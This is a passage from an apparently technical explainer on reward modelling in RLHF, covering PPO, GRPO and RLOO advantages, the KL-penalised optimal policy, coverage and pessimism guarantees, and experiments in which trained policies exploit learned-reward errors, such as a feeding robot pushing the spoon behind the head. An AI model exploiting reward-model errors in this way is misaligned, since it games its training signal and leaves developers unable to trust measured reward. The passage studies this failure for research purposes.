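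Training on the learned reward was compared with two simpler methods, imitating the recorded path and imitating the path people liked best. On held-out journeys, averaged over three navigation policies, imitating the preferred path cut near-collisions by 49.7% compared with imitating the recorded one, and training on the learned reward cut them by 53.1%. Each method was then run 45 times on a real four-legged robot. The success rates work out to 9 successful runs for the recorded path, 22 for the preferred path and 25 for the learned reward. Collisions and interventions fell by 46.4% with the preferred path and 80.1% with the learned reward.

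Most of the improvement in success therefore came from the human preferences and would have been possible without a reward model. Three extra successes in 45 runs could easily be chance, although the drop in collisions is more impressive. The 83.0% also applies only to the kinds of path that people compared, not to the paths the trained policies later chose. The robot trials and laser measurements of clearance are better evidence about the policies' paths, but nobody asked people to compare those paths.

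### Scoring a finished response

For a language model, the algorithm has to turn each response's single score into an update for every token. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for InstructGPT. PPO adds a value function, usually another copy of the language model, which predicts the final return at each token. In the simplest version, if it predicts 0.4 partway through a summary and the final return is 1.0, the next token gets an advantage of about 0.6.

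PPO takes several gradient steps on the same batch of responses. To limit how much these steps change the policy, it compares each token's current probability with its probability when the policy wrote the batch. Once a token with a positive advantage has become, say, 20% more probable, it stops contributing to the gradient. This limits the change from each batch, but the policy can still change a lot over many batches.

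Newer methods drop the value function, which saves memory. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the policy writes several responses to the same prompt, and the advantage of each is

(score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Four summaries with scores of 1, 2, 2 and 3 get advantages of about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4, and every token in a summary gets that summary's advantage. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) notes that adding a constant to all the scores in a group doesn't change the advantages. Comparisons leave such a constant undetermined for each prompt, so it has no effect on training.

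Multiplying the scores by a positive constant doesn't change the advantages either, which can be a problem. Scores of 1.99, 2.00, 2.00 and 2.01 give the same four advantages as before, even if the differences are only noise in the reward model. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) argues that GRPO treats all scores as equally reliable and so amplifies unreliable ones. The usual problem with pass-or-fail rewards is that a group with identical rewards provides no training signal, as *What Broke & Why* warns, but learned scores rarely tie exactly.

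Some methods leave out the division. Lambert describes one called RLOO in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. It takes each response's score and subtracts the average score of the other responses to the same prompt. Lambert also shows that GRPO without the division is the same as RLOO up to a constant factor.

### Reward minus a penalty for moving away

If the only aim is a high score, the best policy is to always give the top-scoring response. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this would be true even with a perfect reward function. In practice, the text becomes repetitive and less fluent. They argue that the spread of a model's probabilities is worth keeping even for summaries, where one might want only the best response, because it also carries information about the model's uncertainty.

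The usual objective therefore subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence from the reference policy:

J(π) = expected learned reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The coefficient β sets how much extra reward is needed to justify moving further from the reference model. PPO usually subtracts the KL penalty from the reward at each token, while GRPO usually adds it to the loss as a separate term. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the same objective is also used in training on verifiable rewards, although Lambert reports that many developers now switch the penalty off for reasoning tasks.

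The best policy under this objective has an exact formula. For one prompt, write r(y) for the learned reward of response y. Then

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

Because r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the two sums combine into one:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / [π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)] )

The expression in square brackets would be a probability distribution if it summed to 1 over all responses. Call its sum Z and divide by it:

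π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting this gives

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical. So the best policy is π\*, the reference policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward.

Suppose the reference policy gives responses A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their learned rewards are 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the weights are 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, 0.3 × e = 0.815 and 0.1 × e² = 0.739. Dividing each weight by their sum, 2.154, gives the second row of the table.

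| β | A | B | C | Expected learned reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.279 | 0.379 | 0.343 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.072 | 0.268 | 0.660 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| 0.25 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.946 | 1.94 | 2.02 |

With β = 1, B is still the most common response even though C scores higher, because the reference policy gave B three times as often as C. As β shrinks, the reward counts for more and the policy gets closer to always giving C.

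The formula also implies that if the reward model overrates a response by 1, the odds of that response against any correctly scored one go up by a factor of exp(1/β). That factor is about 2.7 when β is 1 and 55 when β is 0.25. A later section covers how well the penalty protects against such mistakes in practice.

Korbak and colleagues describe π\* as a Bayesian update, in which the reference policy is the prior and the reward provides the evidence. Their account distinguishes failures where the reward is wrong, so that π\* is a bad policy, from failures where training doesn't get close to π\*. The second kind can happen even when the reward model ranks every response correctly.

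### When an accurate reward model trains slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied how quickly policy-gradient training raises the true reward. Accuracy depends only on how a reward model orders responses. The gradient depends on how far apart their scores are. In the simplest kind of policy, with one adjustable number for each response, the gradient of the expected reward for response y is

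π(y) × (r(y) − average reward under π)

If the policy's usual responses all have nearly the same score, each of these terms is close to zero and the policy hardly changes.

In the following example, both reward models give scores from −1 to 1, and the policy almost never gives response D, which is gibberish.

| Response | Probability | True reward | Accurate model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
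| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 1 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.9 |
| D | almost 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The accurate model ranks all four responses correctly, but most of its score range separates gibberish from everything else, so its scores under this policy have a variance of only about 0.001. The less accurate model wrongly ranks B above C, but its scores have a variance of 0.229. At the start of training with no KL penalty, the true reward rises about 16 times as fast with the less accurate model. With enough training, the less accurate model leads the policy to B, which has a true reward of 0.5, while the accurate model leads it to C, which has a true reward of 1.

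The main theorem of Razin and colleagues gives a minimum time for training to raise the expected reward by a given amount, whether that reward is the learned one or the true one. The minimum is proportional to variance^(−1/3), so a thousandfold cut in variance makes it ten times longer. They also prove that, for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes training arbitrarily slow and an almost completely inaccurate one that makes it fast. Both proofs assume exact gradients and very small steps, and the second also assumes the simple kind of policy used above.

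The experiments used a language model with 2.8 billion parameters and a gold reward model in place of human judgement. Five reward models were trained on different mixes of the policy's own responses and responses from an existing dataset. Another reward was a "squeezed" version of the gold reward, which kept the order of the scores but brought them closer together. All the rewards were on the same overall scale.

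| Reward used for training | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned from an equal mix | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned from the dataset's responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Squeezed gold | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the squeezed reward raised the gold reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the training prompts, training on one of the learned rewards worked better than training on the gold reward directly. With longer training on a learned reward, the gold reward levelled off sooner than when training on the gold reward itself, and it could start to fall.

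After one pass, the variance correlated at 0.83 with the rise in the gold reward, and an average of variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94. Accuracy on the policy's own responses correlated at −0.28, but this is weak evidence about accuracy in general, because the comparison covered only a few reward models and included one built to be accurate and slow. Of the learned models in the table, the one learned from the dataset looks best on the dataset's responses but is the worst on the responses it would have to score in training. Reward models like this gave poor results, and policies tended to exploit their errors.

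Multiplying all the scores by a constant raises their variance but doesn't solve the problem, because when the true gradient is tiny, an estimate from a few responses is mostly noise, and the multiplication enlarges that noise too. Razin and colleagues tried it in preliminary experiments and saw the same trends. GRPO does something similar by dividing by the group's standard deviation. For pass-or-fail rewards, *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) calculates that this weakens the effect of variance on the size of the gradient without removing it.

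The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so there may be no single best reward model. Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, and which one raised the gold reward most depended on the language model. The reward model with the highest variance always produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and the gold reward didn't rise as much.

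## When a reward model can be trusted on unseen trajectories

A reward model learns from one distribution of trajectories and then scores another. Learning theorists have worked out conditions under which success on the first implies success on the second. Most of their results concern the offline case, in which people make all their comparisons before the policy starts training. The results rest on four conditions:

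- People choose in the way the choice model assumes, for example by the Bradley-Terry model applied to summed reward.
- The reward model is flexible enough to represent the true reward.
- People have made enough comparisons.
- The compared trajectories cover what the trained policy does.

If people don't follow the assumed choice model, extra comparisons bring the reward model closer to the wrong function. If they judge by regret, for instance, the standard fit approaches the optimal advantage function instead of the reward, which can mislead an agent once its environment changes. The choice model doesn't have to be Bradley-Terry, though. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, allow any rule under which people are more likely to choose the better trajectory when the difference in reward is larger, provided the learner knows the rule.

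A reward model can also fail because it is too simple to represent everything the person cares about. Suppose it can score the mountain car only by height, but the person also dislikes wasted fuel. The best fit gives height a weight that partly reflects fuel use, depending on how height and fuel use were correlated in the compared clips. If the new policy burns more fuel to reach the same height, that weight is wrong, and collecting more comparisons from the old policy won't correct it.

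With too few comparisons, the reward model fits noise in people's answers. The number needed depends partly on the range of the rewards. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people prefer the higher-scoring trajectory 99.995% of the time when the scores differ by 10 and 99.998% of the time when they differ by 11. Distinguishing these two cases would take roughly 200,000 comparisons of such pairs. The theorems below therefore assume that rewards stay within a fixed range, and their guarantees weaken quickly as that range widens.

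Coverage is the condition that policy training itself puts at risk, because training changes which trajectories the policy produces.

### How errors grow when the policy moves

Write p(τ) for the frequency of trajectory τ in the training distribution and q(τ) for its frequency under the policy. Write e(τ) for the size of the reward model's error on τ, once the learned and true rewards share a zero point. The expected error under the policy is the sum of q(τ)e(τ) over all trajectories. Multiplying and dividing each term by p(τ) gives

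Σ q(τ) e(τ) = Σ [q(τ) / p(τ)] × p(τ) e(τ)

Let C be the largest value of q(τ)/p(τ). Replacing every ratio by C can only increase the sum, so

Σ q(τ) e(τ) ≤ C × Σ p(τ) e(τ)

The expected error under the policy is at most C times the expected error on the training distribution. Jiang and Xie (2025) use this inequality in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* to extend guarantees from a fixed dataset to a policy that did not produce it.

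Suppose a reward model has an error of 1 throughout a region that contains 0.1% of the training trajectories, and no error elsewhere. Its average error on the training distribution is 0.001. If half of a policy's trajectories fall in that region, the policy visits it 500 times as often as the training data did, so the expected error is 500 × 0.001 = 0.5. In this case, the two sides of the inequality are equal.

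A held-out set would not expose the problem. Of 1,000 comparisons, about two would include a trajectory from the region. Getting both wrong instead of right would lower measured accuracy by about 0.2 points, which is less than the standard error of 1.4 points at 70% accuracy.

A policy can also reach the region with little optimisation. Suppose every trajectory has the same true reward, and the reward model overrates those in the region by 1. Under the KL-penalised objective from the previous section, with the training distribution as the reference policy, the best policy produces trajectories in the region half the time when β is about 0.145. Its KL divergence from the reference is then about 2.8, roughly a fifth of that for the final summarisation policy of Stiennon and colleagues.

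If the region never appears in the training data, C is infinite and the inequality gives no guarantee. The reward model may still be accurate there, but its fit to the comparisons is not evidence that it is.

### From small errors to a good policy

Let J(π) be the expected true reward of policy π and Ĵ(π) its expected learned reward. Let π\* be the policy with the highest true reward and π̂ the one with the highest learned reward, which training is trying to find. The shortfall of π̂ splits into three parts:

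J(π\*) − J(π̂) = [J(π\*) − Ĵ(π\*)] + [Ĵ(π\*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

The middle part is never positive, because no policy has a higher learned reward than π̂. The shortfall is therefore at most the amount by which the reward model underrates the best policy, plus the amount by which it overrates the trained policy. If training stops before reaching the highest learned reward, the remaining gap adds to the shortfall.

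Data that cover the best policy limit how much the reward model can underrate it. It is harder to limit how much the model overrates the policy that training chooses, because nobody knows in advance which policy that will be. A guarantee for plain reward maximisation therefore has to assume that the data cover every policy training might return, which theorists call all-policy coverage.

Often, no training distribution can keep this ratio small for every policy. Jiang and Xie give the example of a tree in which every sequence of actions leads to a different place. With two actions at each of 20 steps, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible trajectories. At least one of them must make up no more than a millionth of the training distribution. If a policy always produces that trajectory, the ratio of its frequency under the policy to its frequency in training is at least a million. Text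 forms a tree of this kind, with thousands of branches at every token.

### Pessimism

A pessimistic learner scores each policy by the lowest value consistent with the data. Call this value J⁻(π), and now let π̂ be the policy for which it is highest. As long as J⁻ never exceeds the true value,

J(π\*) − J(π̂) ≤ J(π\*) − J⁻(π̂) ≤ J(π\*) − J⁻(π\*)

Overrating of the chosen policy no longer matters. Only the learner's uncertainty about the best policy does, so the data need to cover only that policy. If they don't, the same argument applies to any good policy they do cover, and the pessimistic learner will do about as well as that policy or better.

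Suppose many comparisons give response A an estimated value of 0.70 ± 0.05, and a handful give response B to the same prompt an estimated value of 0.90 ± 0.60. A learner that uses the best estimate picks B, whose true value could be as low as 0.30. A pessimistic learner compares the lower bounds, 0.65 and 0.30, and picks A. The drawback of pessimism is that it gives up gains the data can't support, so if B is really worth 1.2, the learner misses a much better response.

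With a reward model, the learner keeps every reward function that fits the comparisons almost as well as the best one, and scores each policy by whichever of them gives it the lowest value. In the earlier example of two features that were always equal, the new trajectory (0, 10) could score anything from 0 to 10. A pessimistic learner scores it 0 and prefers the familiar trajectory (3, 3), which scores 3 whichever weights are right. Comparisons can't determine a constant added to every trajectory's reward, so Zhan and colleagues measure each policy's value relative to a reference, such as the average trajectory in the data. Otherwise, the learner could lower every score by changing the constant.

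Searching over all these reward functions is computationally hard, so practical methods approximate the search, for example with reward model ensembles (covered in a later section). The KL penalty is a cruder substitute because it penalizes unusual responses regardless of which responses people compared.

### When the best-fitting reward fails

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) proved in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that using pessimism instead of ordinary fitting can be decisive. They assume that people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the true reward is a weighted sum of known, bounded features. For a language model, the features would be the output of the network with its last layer removed, and fitting would adjust only the weights of a new final layer.

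Their counterexample has four actions, which can stand for four responses to one prompt. The true reward depends on two features, with weights of −1 and 0.1.

| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | −0.9 |
| B | (1, 0) | −1.0 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 |
| D | (0, 1) | 0.1 |

People compare A with B n − 1 times and B with C once. A and B differ only in the second feature, so those n − 1 comparisons determine its weight. The weight of the first feature depends entirely on the single comparison between B and C.

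C is better than B by 1, but under Bradley-Terry noise B wins the comparison with probability 27%. When B wins, the best fit gives the first feature a positive weight and ranks either A or B highest. Both are worse than D by at least 1, so the expected shortfall is at least 0.27, and more comparisons of A with B don't reduce it. The theorem states a looser lower bound of 0.1 for every n greater than 1.

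A pessimistic learner avoids the mistake by choosing C or D. Nobody compared D with anything, but D differs from C exactly as A differs from B, and its value relative to C depends only on the second weight, which the learner has estimated accurately. The values of A and B relative to C depend on the first weight and could be very low. The learner settles on D once enough comparisons establish that the second weight is positive, and its shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

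The general guarantee has the same structure. For d features and n comparisons, with probability at least 1 − δ, the pessimistic policy has a shortfall of at most

constant × Λ × √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) )

leaving out a small regularisation term. The coverage term Λ is large when the best policy's average features, measured from a reference point, lie in a direction along which the compared pairs rarely differed. The factor γ shrinks exponentially as the range of possible rewards widens. Zhu and colleagues also prove a lower bound proportional to Λ√(d/n), which means that no other method can improve on this dependence on coverage, features and comparisons by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

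### Covering steps is not covering trajectories

Zhan and colleagues removed the restriction to weighted sums. In their setting, the true reward can be any function of the whole trajectory, as long as it is bounded and belongs to the class of functions that the learner considers. The class can include neural networks. For N comparisons and a known environment, the pessimistic policy falls short of a chosen target policy by at most

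constant × C × κ × √( log(M/δ) / N )

M measures the size of the class. The factor κ is larger when the least informative comparisons reveal less about the reward. Under the Bradley-Terry model, it is about 5 if trajectory rewards span a range of 1, and about 22,000 if they span a range of 10. The coverage coefficient C is the largest ratio, over reward functions in the class, of average error on the target policy to root-mean-square error on the training pairs. With the training data as the reference, C is at most the square root of the largest ratio of a trajectory's frequency under the target policy to its frequency in the training data, and it can be much smaller.

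If the target is the policy that produced the data, C is zero. A pessimistic learner will then, with high probability, learn a policy at least as good as that one, which plain reward maximisation does not guarantee.

In control tasks, the data need to cover whole trajectories as well as individual steps, because a dataset can cover every step well and contain almost none of the new policy's trajectories. Suppose the policy that collected the data chose between two actions with equal probability, and the new policy always takes the first. The new policy is then twice as likely to take that action at each step, but 2²⁰ (about a million) times as likely to take it 20 times in a row.

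Zhan and colleagues proved that coverage of steps is not enough in general, even when the true reward is a sum over steps. In their counterexample, only the last two actions matter. Each can be left or right, and one of these options is worth 1 each time it is chosen, while the other is worth 0.

| Last two actions | Share of the data | Reward if left is good | Reward if right is good |
|---|---|---|---|
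| Left, left | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Left, right | Half | 1 | 1 |
| Right, left | Half | 1 | 1 |
| Right, right | 0 | 0 | 2 |

At each step, each action appears in half the data, so no step ratio is greater than 2. But every trajectory in the data has a total reward of 1, whichever action is good, so people choose between any two with equal probability. Even unlimited comparisons can't show which action is good. Whatever policy the learner picks, even with pessimism, its shortfall is at least 1 in one of the two cases.

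A second lower bound uses coverage of whole trajectories, so C is now the largest ratio of trajectory frequencies. Once N is large, the worst-case shortfall of any method shrinks no faster than √((C − 1)/N). The pessimistic method nearly achieves this rate.

The counterexample depends on unusual data, in which the second action in every trajectory is the opposite of the first. If each action had depended only on the current state, a quarter of the trajectories would have been "left, left", and comparing them with the others would have shown which action was good.

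*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proved that step coverage is enough for data of this kind, if the true reward is also a sum over steps. Errors at different steps can cancel in a trajectory's total, as they do in the counterexample. But when the policy depends only on the current state, then among trajectories that pass through the same state, what happens before it is independent of what happens after it. If the error before that state varied a lot between these trajectories, the error after it could not always cancel the variation, and the total would be wrong for many of them. So if the error on whole trajectories is small, the error before and the error after any state that the data visit often must each be nearly constant.

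For a task with H steps and n comparisons, Jia and colleagues show that the expected error in the difference in reward between two policies is at most proportional to

H^(3/2) × V × e^(2V) × √( C × log(M/δ) / n )

where V is the largest possible return, M is the size of the class of functions and C is the larger of the two policies' step ratios. This bound is for the ordinary maximum-likelihood fit, so using it for a policy trained on that fit again requires coverage of every policy that training might return. The factor e^(2V) comes from the Bradley-Terry model, and similar exponential factors appear throughout this literature.

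The result doesn't help with a language model trained token by token, because the state is the whole text so far, so covering the last step means covering the complete response. The difference between covering steps and covering whole trajectories matters for robots and games, where many histories can lead to the same state.

### The cost of judging only whole trajectories

Even with good step coverage, a single judgement on a long trajectory carries less information than a reward at every step. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, measured the cost. They first assume that each trajectory comes with a noisy score whose average equals its total reward, and that each step is worth between 0 and 1. As well as a class of reward functions that contains the true one, their algorithm needs a class of value functions rich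 enough to represent the updates it makes. Under these assumptions, and with enough rounds of training, a pessimistic algorithm has a shortfall of at most about

H² × √( C / n )

where C is now the step ratio for the best policy alone. Ren and Xie also prove a lower bound that grows as H²/√n, so in the worst case the number of trajectories needed for a given accuracy grows as H⁴. A task that is twice as long needs 16 times as many. With a reward recorded at every step, the corresponding lower bound grows as H³, or eight times as many. The hard case is a fixed sequence of states with two actions at each one and good coverage, so neither exploration nor an unpredictable environment explains the extra cost. It comes from compressing H rewards into one number.

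The upper bound extends to Bradley-Terry comparisons between trajectories. The leading term is still H²√(C/n), but constants from the choice model multiply it. These constants depend on the range of possible returns, which here grows with the length of the task. The result is most useful for tasks in which that range stays modest.

The guarantees no longer hold when the goal is not a sum over steps. In some tasks, a trajectory succeeds only if every step is right, just as one error in a proof makes the result invalid. For some of these tasks, with predictable transitions and a step ratio of at most 2, the number of success-or-failure labels needed grows as 2^H, where H is the number of steps. At 20 steps, any method needs more than 260,000 labelled trajectories to get its expected shortfall below 1/8 in the worst case. So many are needed because almost every trajectory in the data fails,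 and a failure label doesn't show which step was wrong.

### Reward shift and a clipped KL penalty

These theorems use an idealised training objective. In practice, developers estimate the KL penalty from sampled responses, and they often clip the logarithm of π(y)/π₀(y) at a threshold τ so that a few extreme responses don't dominate. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, worked out how far the objective measured this way can be from the objective with the true reward and the exact penalty.

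Their bound applies to a fixed policy, tested on n prompts with K responses each. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most the sum of three terms:

- sampling: (1 + 2βτ) × ( √(log(4/δ) / 2n) + √(log(4/δ) / 2nK) )
- reward shift: C × √E
- clipping: β × the average amount that clipping removes from the log ratio

In the reward-shift term, E is the reward model's mean squared error on its training distribution. The coefficient C again measures coverage, but uses the root-mean-square of the frequency ratio instead of its maximum. The theorem assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that C and E are finite, and that the exact log ratio has a finite average size.

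For the region that makes up 0.1% of the training data, the reward-shift term gives the same answer as the simpler inequality. The mean squared error is 0.001, and multiplying its square root (0.032) by the coefficient C (15.8) gives 0.5. The policy produces the region's responses 500 times as often as the reference does, so the log ratio of their probabilities is 6.2, and a threshold of 5 removes 1.2 of it. The terms below use β = 0.1, four responses per prompt and δ = 0.05.

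| Term | 1,000 test prompts | 100,000 test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Reward shift | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Clipping | 0.06 | 0.06 |

More testing with the same reward model shrinks only the sampling term, so a developer could measure the policy's learned reward very precisely and still be wrong about its true reward by half the reward scale. In this example, clipping also weakens the penalty in the region where the reward model is wrong. Tang and colleagues recommend choosing the clipping threshold based on the amount of data. The threshold that minimises their bound clips about 14% of responses with 1,000 prompts and 1.4% with 100,000.

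Better comparisons can reduce the reward-shift term by lowering the reward model's error on the training distribution or by bringing that distribution closer to what the policy produces. But developers can't easily calculate the term for a real system, because it depends on the error relative to the true reward, which preference labels don't directly reveal.

A second theorem covers policies chosen after looking at the test results. It adds a penalty for that choice to the sampling term and averages the other two terms over the policies under consideration.

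### Do neural networks escape these limits?

On new pairs from the training distribution, neural networks often generalise far better than such bounds guarantee. If log M grows in proportion to the number of weights, as it roughly does for linear models, then the bound for a reward model with 6.7 billion weights and 100,000 comparisons is hundreds of times larger than the largest possible error. But the reward model of that size trained by Stiennon and colleagues predicted held-out choices about as well as one labeler predicts another's.

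The theory is also weakest for neural networks. When Zhu and colleagues allowed rewards that are not weighted sums of fixed features, their bound included an error term that did not shrink with more data. This limitation of the proof doesn't show that real networks have such an error. Zhan and colleagues avoided the problem by bounding errors in the reward itself rather than in the weights.

Success on held-out pairs supports the claim that networks need fewer comparisons than the bounds suggest. It doesn't test coverage, because held-out pairs come from the training distribution.

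Coverage may also be better than the ratio of frequencies suggests, because that ratio allows for any pattern of error, even a reward model that is perfect on every compared trajectory and absurd on all the others. Real reward models are more constrained. Jiang and Xie describe measures of coverage that consider only the errors a given class of functions can make, and these can stay finite when the ratio of frequencies is infinite. Response D in the four-response example had an infinite ratio, yet the comparisons determined its value relative to C. Nearly every long text is likewise absent from the comparisons, so a reward model that needed to have seen the exact response would be useless.

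This weakens the coverage condition but does not remove it. The comparisons must still determine how people value each feature that the new policy changes. One can check this if the reward model is linear and its features are known. If the reward model is a neural network, nobody knows in advance which features it will rely on for an unfamiliar response, or whether those features were only correlated with what people wanted.

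Experiments by Razin and colleagues suggest that the loss is partial. On the policy's own responses, the reward model learned from an existing dataset beat guessing by only about half as much as the one learned from those responses. They made this comparison before the policy began training on the reward, so nothing had yet pushed it towards the reward model's mistakes.

The reply is weakest on optimisation pressure. A reward model can perform well on average on unfamiliar trajectories and still make large errors on a few of them, and training favours trajectories that the model overrates. A test of the reply should therefore separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of optimisation. One could compare the reward model's error on two policies whose trajectories are about equally rare in its training data, only one of which was trained on that reward model. Similar errors would suggest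 that networks stay as accurate under optimisation as they do on novel trajectories. If the error is much larger for the policy trained on the reward model, ordinary generalisation tests are weak evidence of safety under optimisation.

Such a test needs a known true reward or fresh human comparisons of the trained policy's trajectories, including comparisons with older ones. Repeating the test at several points in training would show whether the error rises as fast as coverage falls. It would also help to change the training data so that two features no longer occur together, refit the reward model, and see whether its scores for the new policy change. If they do, the original scores depended on how the network happened to generalize where the comparisons didn't separate the two features.

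## How reward models fail on unseen trajectories

A reward model can learn to reward a feature that only appeared alongside the behavior people wanted, and a policy trained on that model may then produce the feature without the behavior.

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) describes a clear case of this in a simulated robot that feeds a person with a spoon. The true reward includes a penalty for the distance between the spoon and the mouth. In most of the compared trajectories, the spoon approached from the front, so the reward model could fit the comparisons with a signed distance, which becomes negative once the spoon passes the mouth.

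| Position of the spoon | Reward based on distance | Reward based on signed distance |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cm in front of the mouth | −30 | −30 |
| 10 cm in front | −10 | −10 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 20 cm behind | −20 | +20 |

The two rewards agree in front of the face, where the data had many examples, but the signed version keeps rising behind the head, where the data had few. The learned reward behaved like the signed version, and training on it drove the spoon towards the head and even behind it. The policy moved to a region where the frequency ratio in the coverage inequality was very large.

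### Accurate reward models and bad policies

Tien and colleagues tested three tasks in detail. One was the feeding task. In the others, a two-jointed arm called Reacher had to touch a target, and another robot had to scratch an itch on a person's arm. To get trajectories of varying quality, they took a policy trained on the true reward and replaced between none and all of its actions with random ones. A program used the true reward to compare every pair among 324 trajectories, which gave 52,326 comparisons with no labelling errors. The reward model received all the inputs it needed to work out the true reward.

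On 1,770 comparisons of new trajectories from the same source as the training data, the reward models picked the better one 96.6% of the time for Reacher, 97.6% for feeding and 92.8% for scratching, but the policies trained on these reward models did badly.

| Task | Policy trained on | Learned reward | True reward | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | Learned reward | 45.0 | −42.7 | 10% |
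| Reacher | True reward | 3.4 | −5.6 | 83% |
| Feeding | Learned reward | 277.2 | −27.4 | 60% |
| Feeding | True reward | 124.0 | 128.9 | 99% |
| Scratching | Learned reward | 16.6 | −47.2 | 1% |
| Scratching | True reward | 10.3 | 248.4 | 97% |

In all three tasks, the successful policy has a lower learned reward than the unsuccessful one, so optimising the same reward better would not produce the successful policy. If the reward model were right and the low success rate came from the reinforcement learning algorithm failing to maximise its score, the successful policy would have the higher learned reward.

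On HalfCheetah, the two-legged running robot, the reward model ranked the policies correctly, but the algorithm that trained the policy didn't find the better one. With the same number of comparisons, the learned reward was 816 for the policy trained on the true reward and 191 for the policy trained on the learned reward. Tien and colleagues think the reward was easy to learn because it depends almost entirely on forward speed.

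Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate from 6% to 60% in feeding, but only from 4% to 10% in Reacher and from 0% to 1% in scratching. The extra comparisons came from the same mix of expert and random actions, so they added little information about behaviour outside that mix.

The Reacher arm folded up and spun. The reward model had correctly scored a folded arm below a successful reach in the test data. But speed was slightly correlated with reward in the training data, so the model put a small positive weight on speed. If that weight were 0.05, speeds of up to 5 would add at most 0.25 to the reward at each step, which is too little to change many comparisons. An arm spinning at a speed of 200 would get 10 per step, which could outweigh everything else in the reward.

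Developers can look for warning signs even when they don't know the true reward. The feeding policy received more than twice the learned reward of a policy that nearly always succeeded, and developers could make a similar comparison with a few good demonstrations. Tien and colleagues also plotted how the learned reward responds to each input. For feeding, the slope should change sign when the spoon reaches the mouth, but it stayed nearly constant. They also trained a classifier to distinguish the policy's states and actions from those in the training data, which gives an estimate of the KL divergence between the two.

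Using that estimate as a penalty during training made performance worse, apparently because the policy exploited errors in the classifier too. Collecting new comparisons didn't fix the problem either. Over 50 rounds, the researchers added comparisons of ten trajectories from the latest policy and trained the reward model and policy a little further each time. The policy still performed poorly, even though test error stayed very low.

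### Irrelevant inputs, wrong labels and hidden information

The most direct remedy is to remove the inputs that can mislead the reward model. The true reward for Reacher depends only on the distance to the target and the force applied, so the researchers removed joint angles and speeds. Performance improved drastically, and it was worse the more irrelevant inputs they left in. This remedy requires knowing which inputs are irrelevant, and it did not help with the feeding task, where the misleading input was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the reward model needs.

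Labelling errors made the policies much worse, even though the reward models' test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels. The errors came from a simulated person who chose according to the Bradley-Terry model and so sometimes picked the worse trajectory, mislabelling just under 3% of pairs. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than others with 98.5%.

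To see why, Tien and colleagues measured the distance between each learned reward and the true one, ignoring harmless differences such as an added constant. This distance depends on the states used to measure it.

| Labels for the feeding task | Distance on training data | Distance on the policy's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| With errors | 0.136 | 0.164 |

The reward model trained on flawed labels was closer to the true reward on the training data but further from it on the policy's behaviour. A larger network showed the same pattern compared with a smaller one. The model that looks better on the training distribution can therefore be worse for training a policy.

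Hiding information from the reward model caused the largest drop in success. When the reward model couldn't observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled what was on it, and succeeded in 4% of runs, compared with 97% when the food was visible. The same task had a 60% success rate in the main experiment, so results vary a lot with the set-up. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded in 99% of runs without observing the food, so the failure came from the reward model, which needed information about the food to learn what people were judging. This failure was easier to detect because the learned reward was already far from the true one on the training data, at a distance of 0.684.

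A reward model can fail even when its raw inputs contain the right information. In the scratching task, the inputs included the positions and forces that define a scratch, but neither more data nor a larger network produced a policy that could scratch. Adding a single input that recorded whether the robot had just scratched the target greatly improved performance.

### Finding comparisons that separate the features

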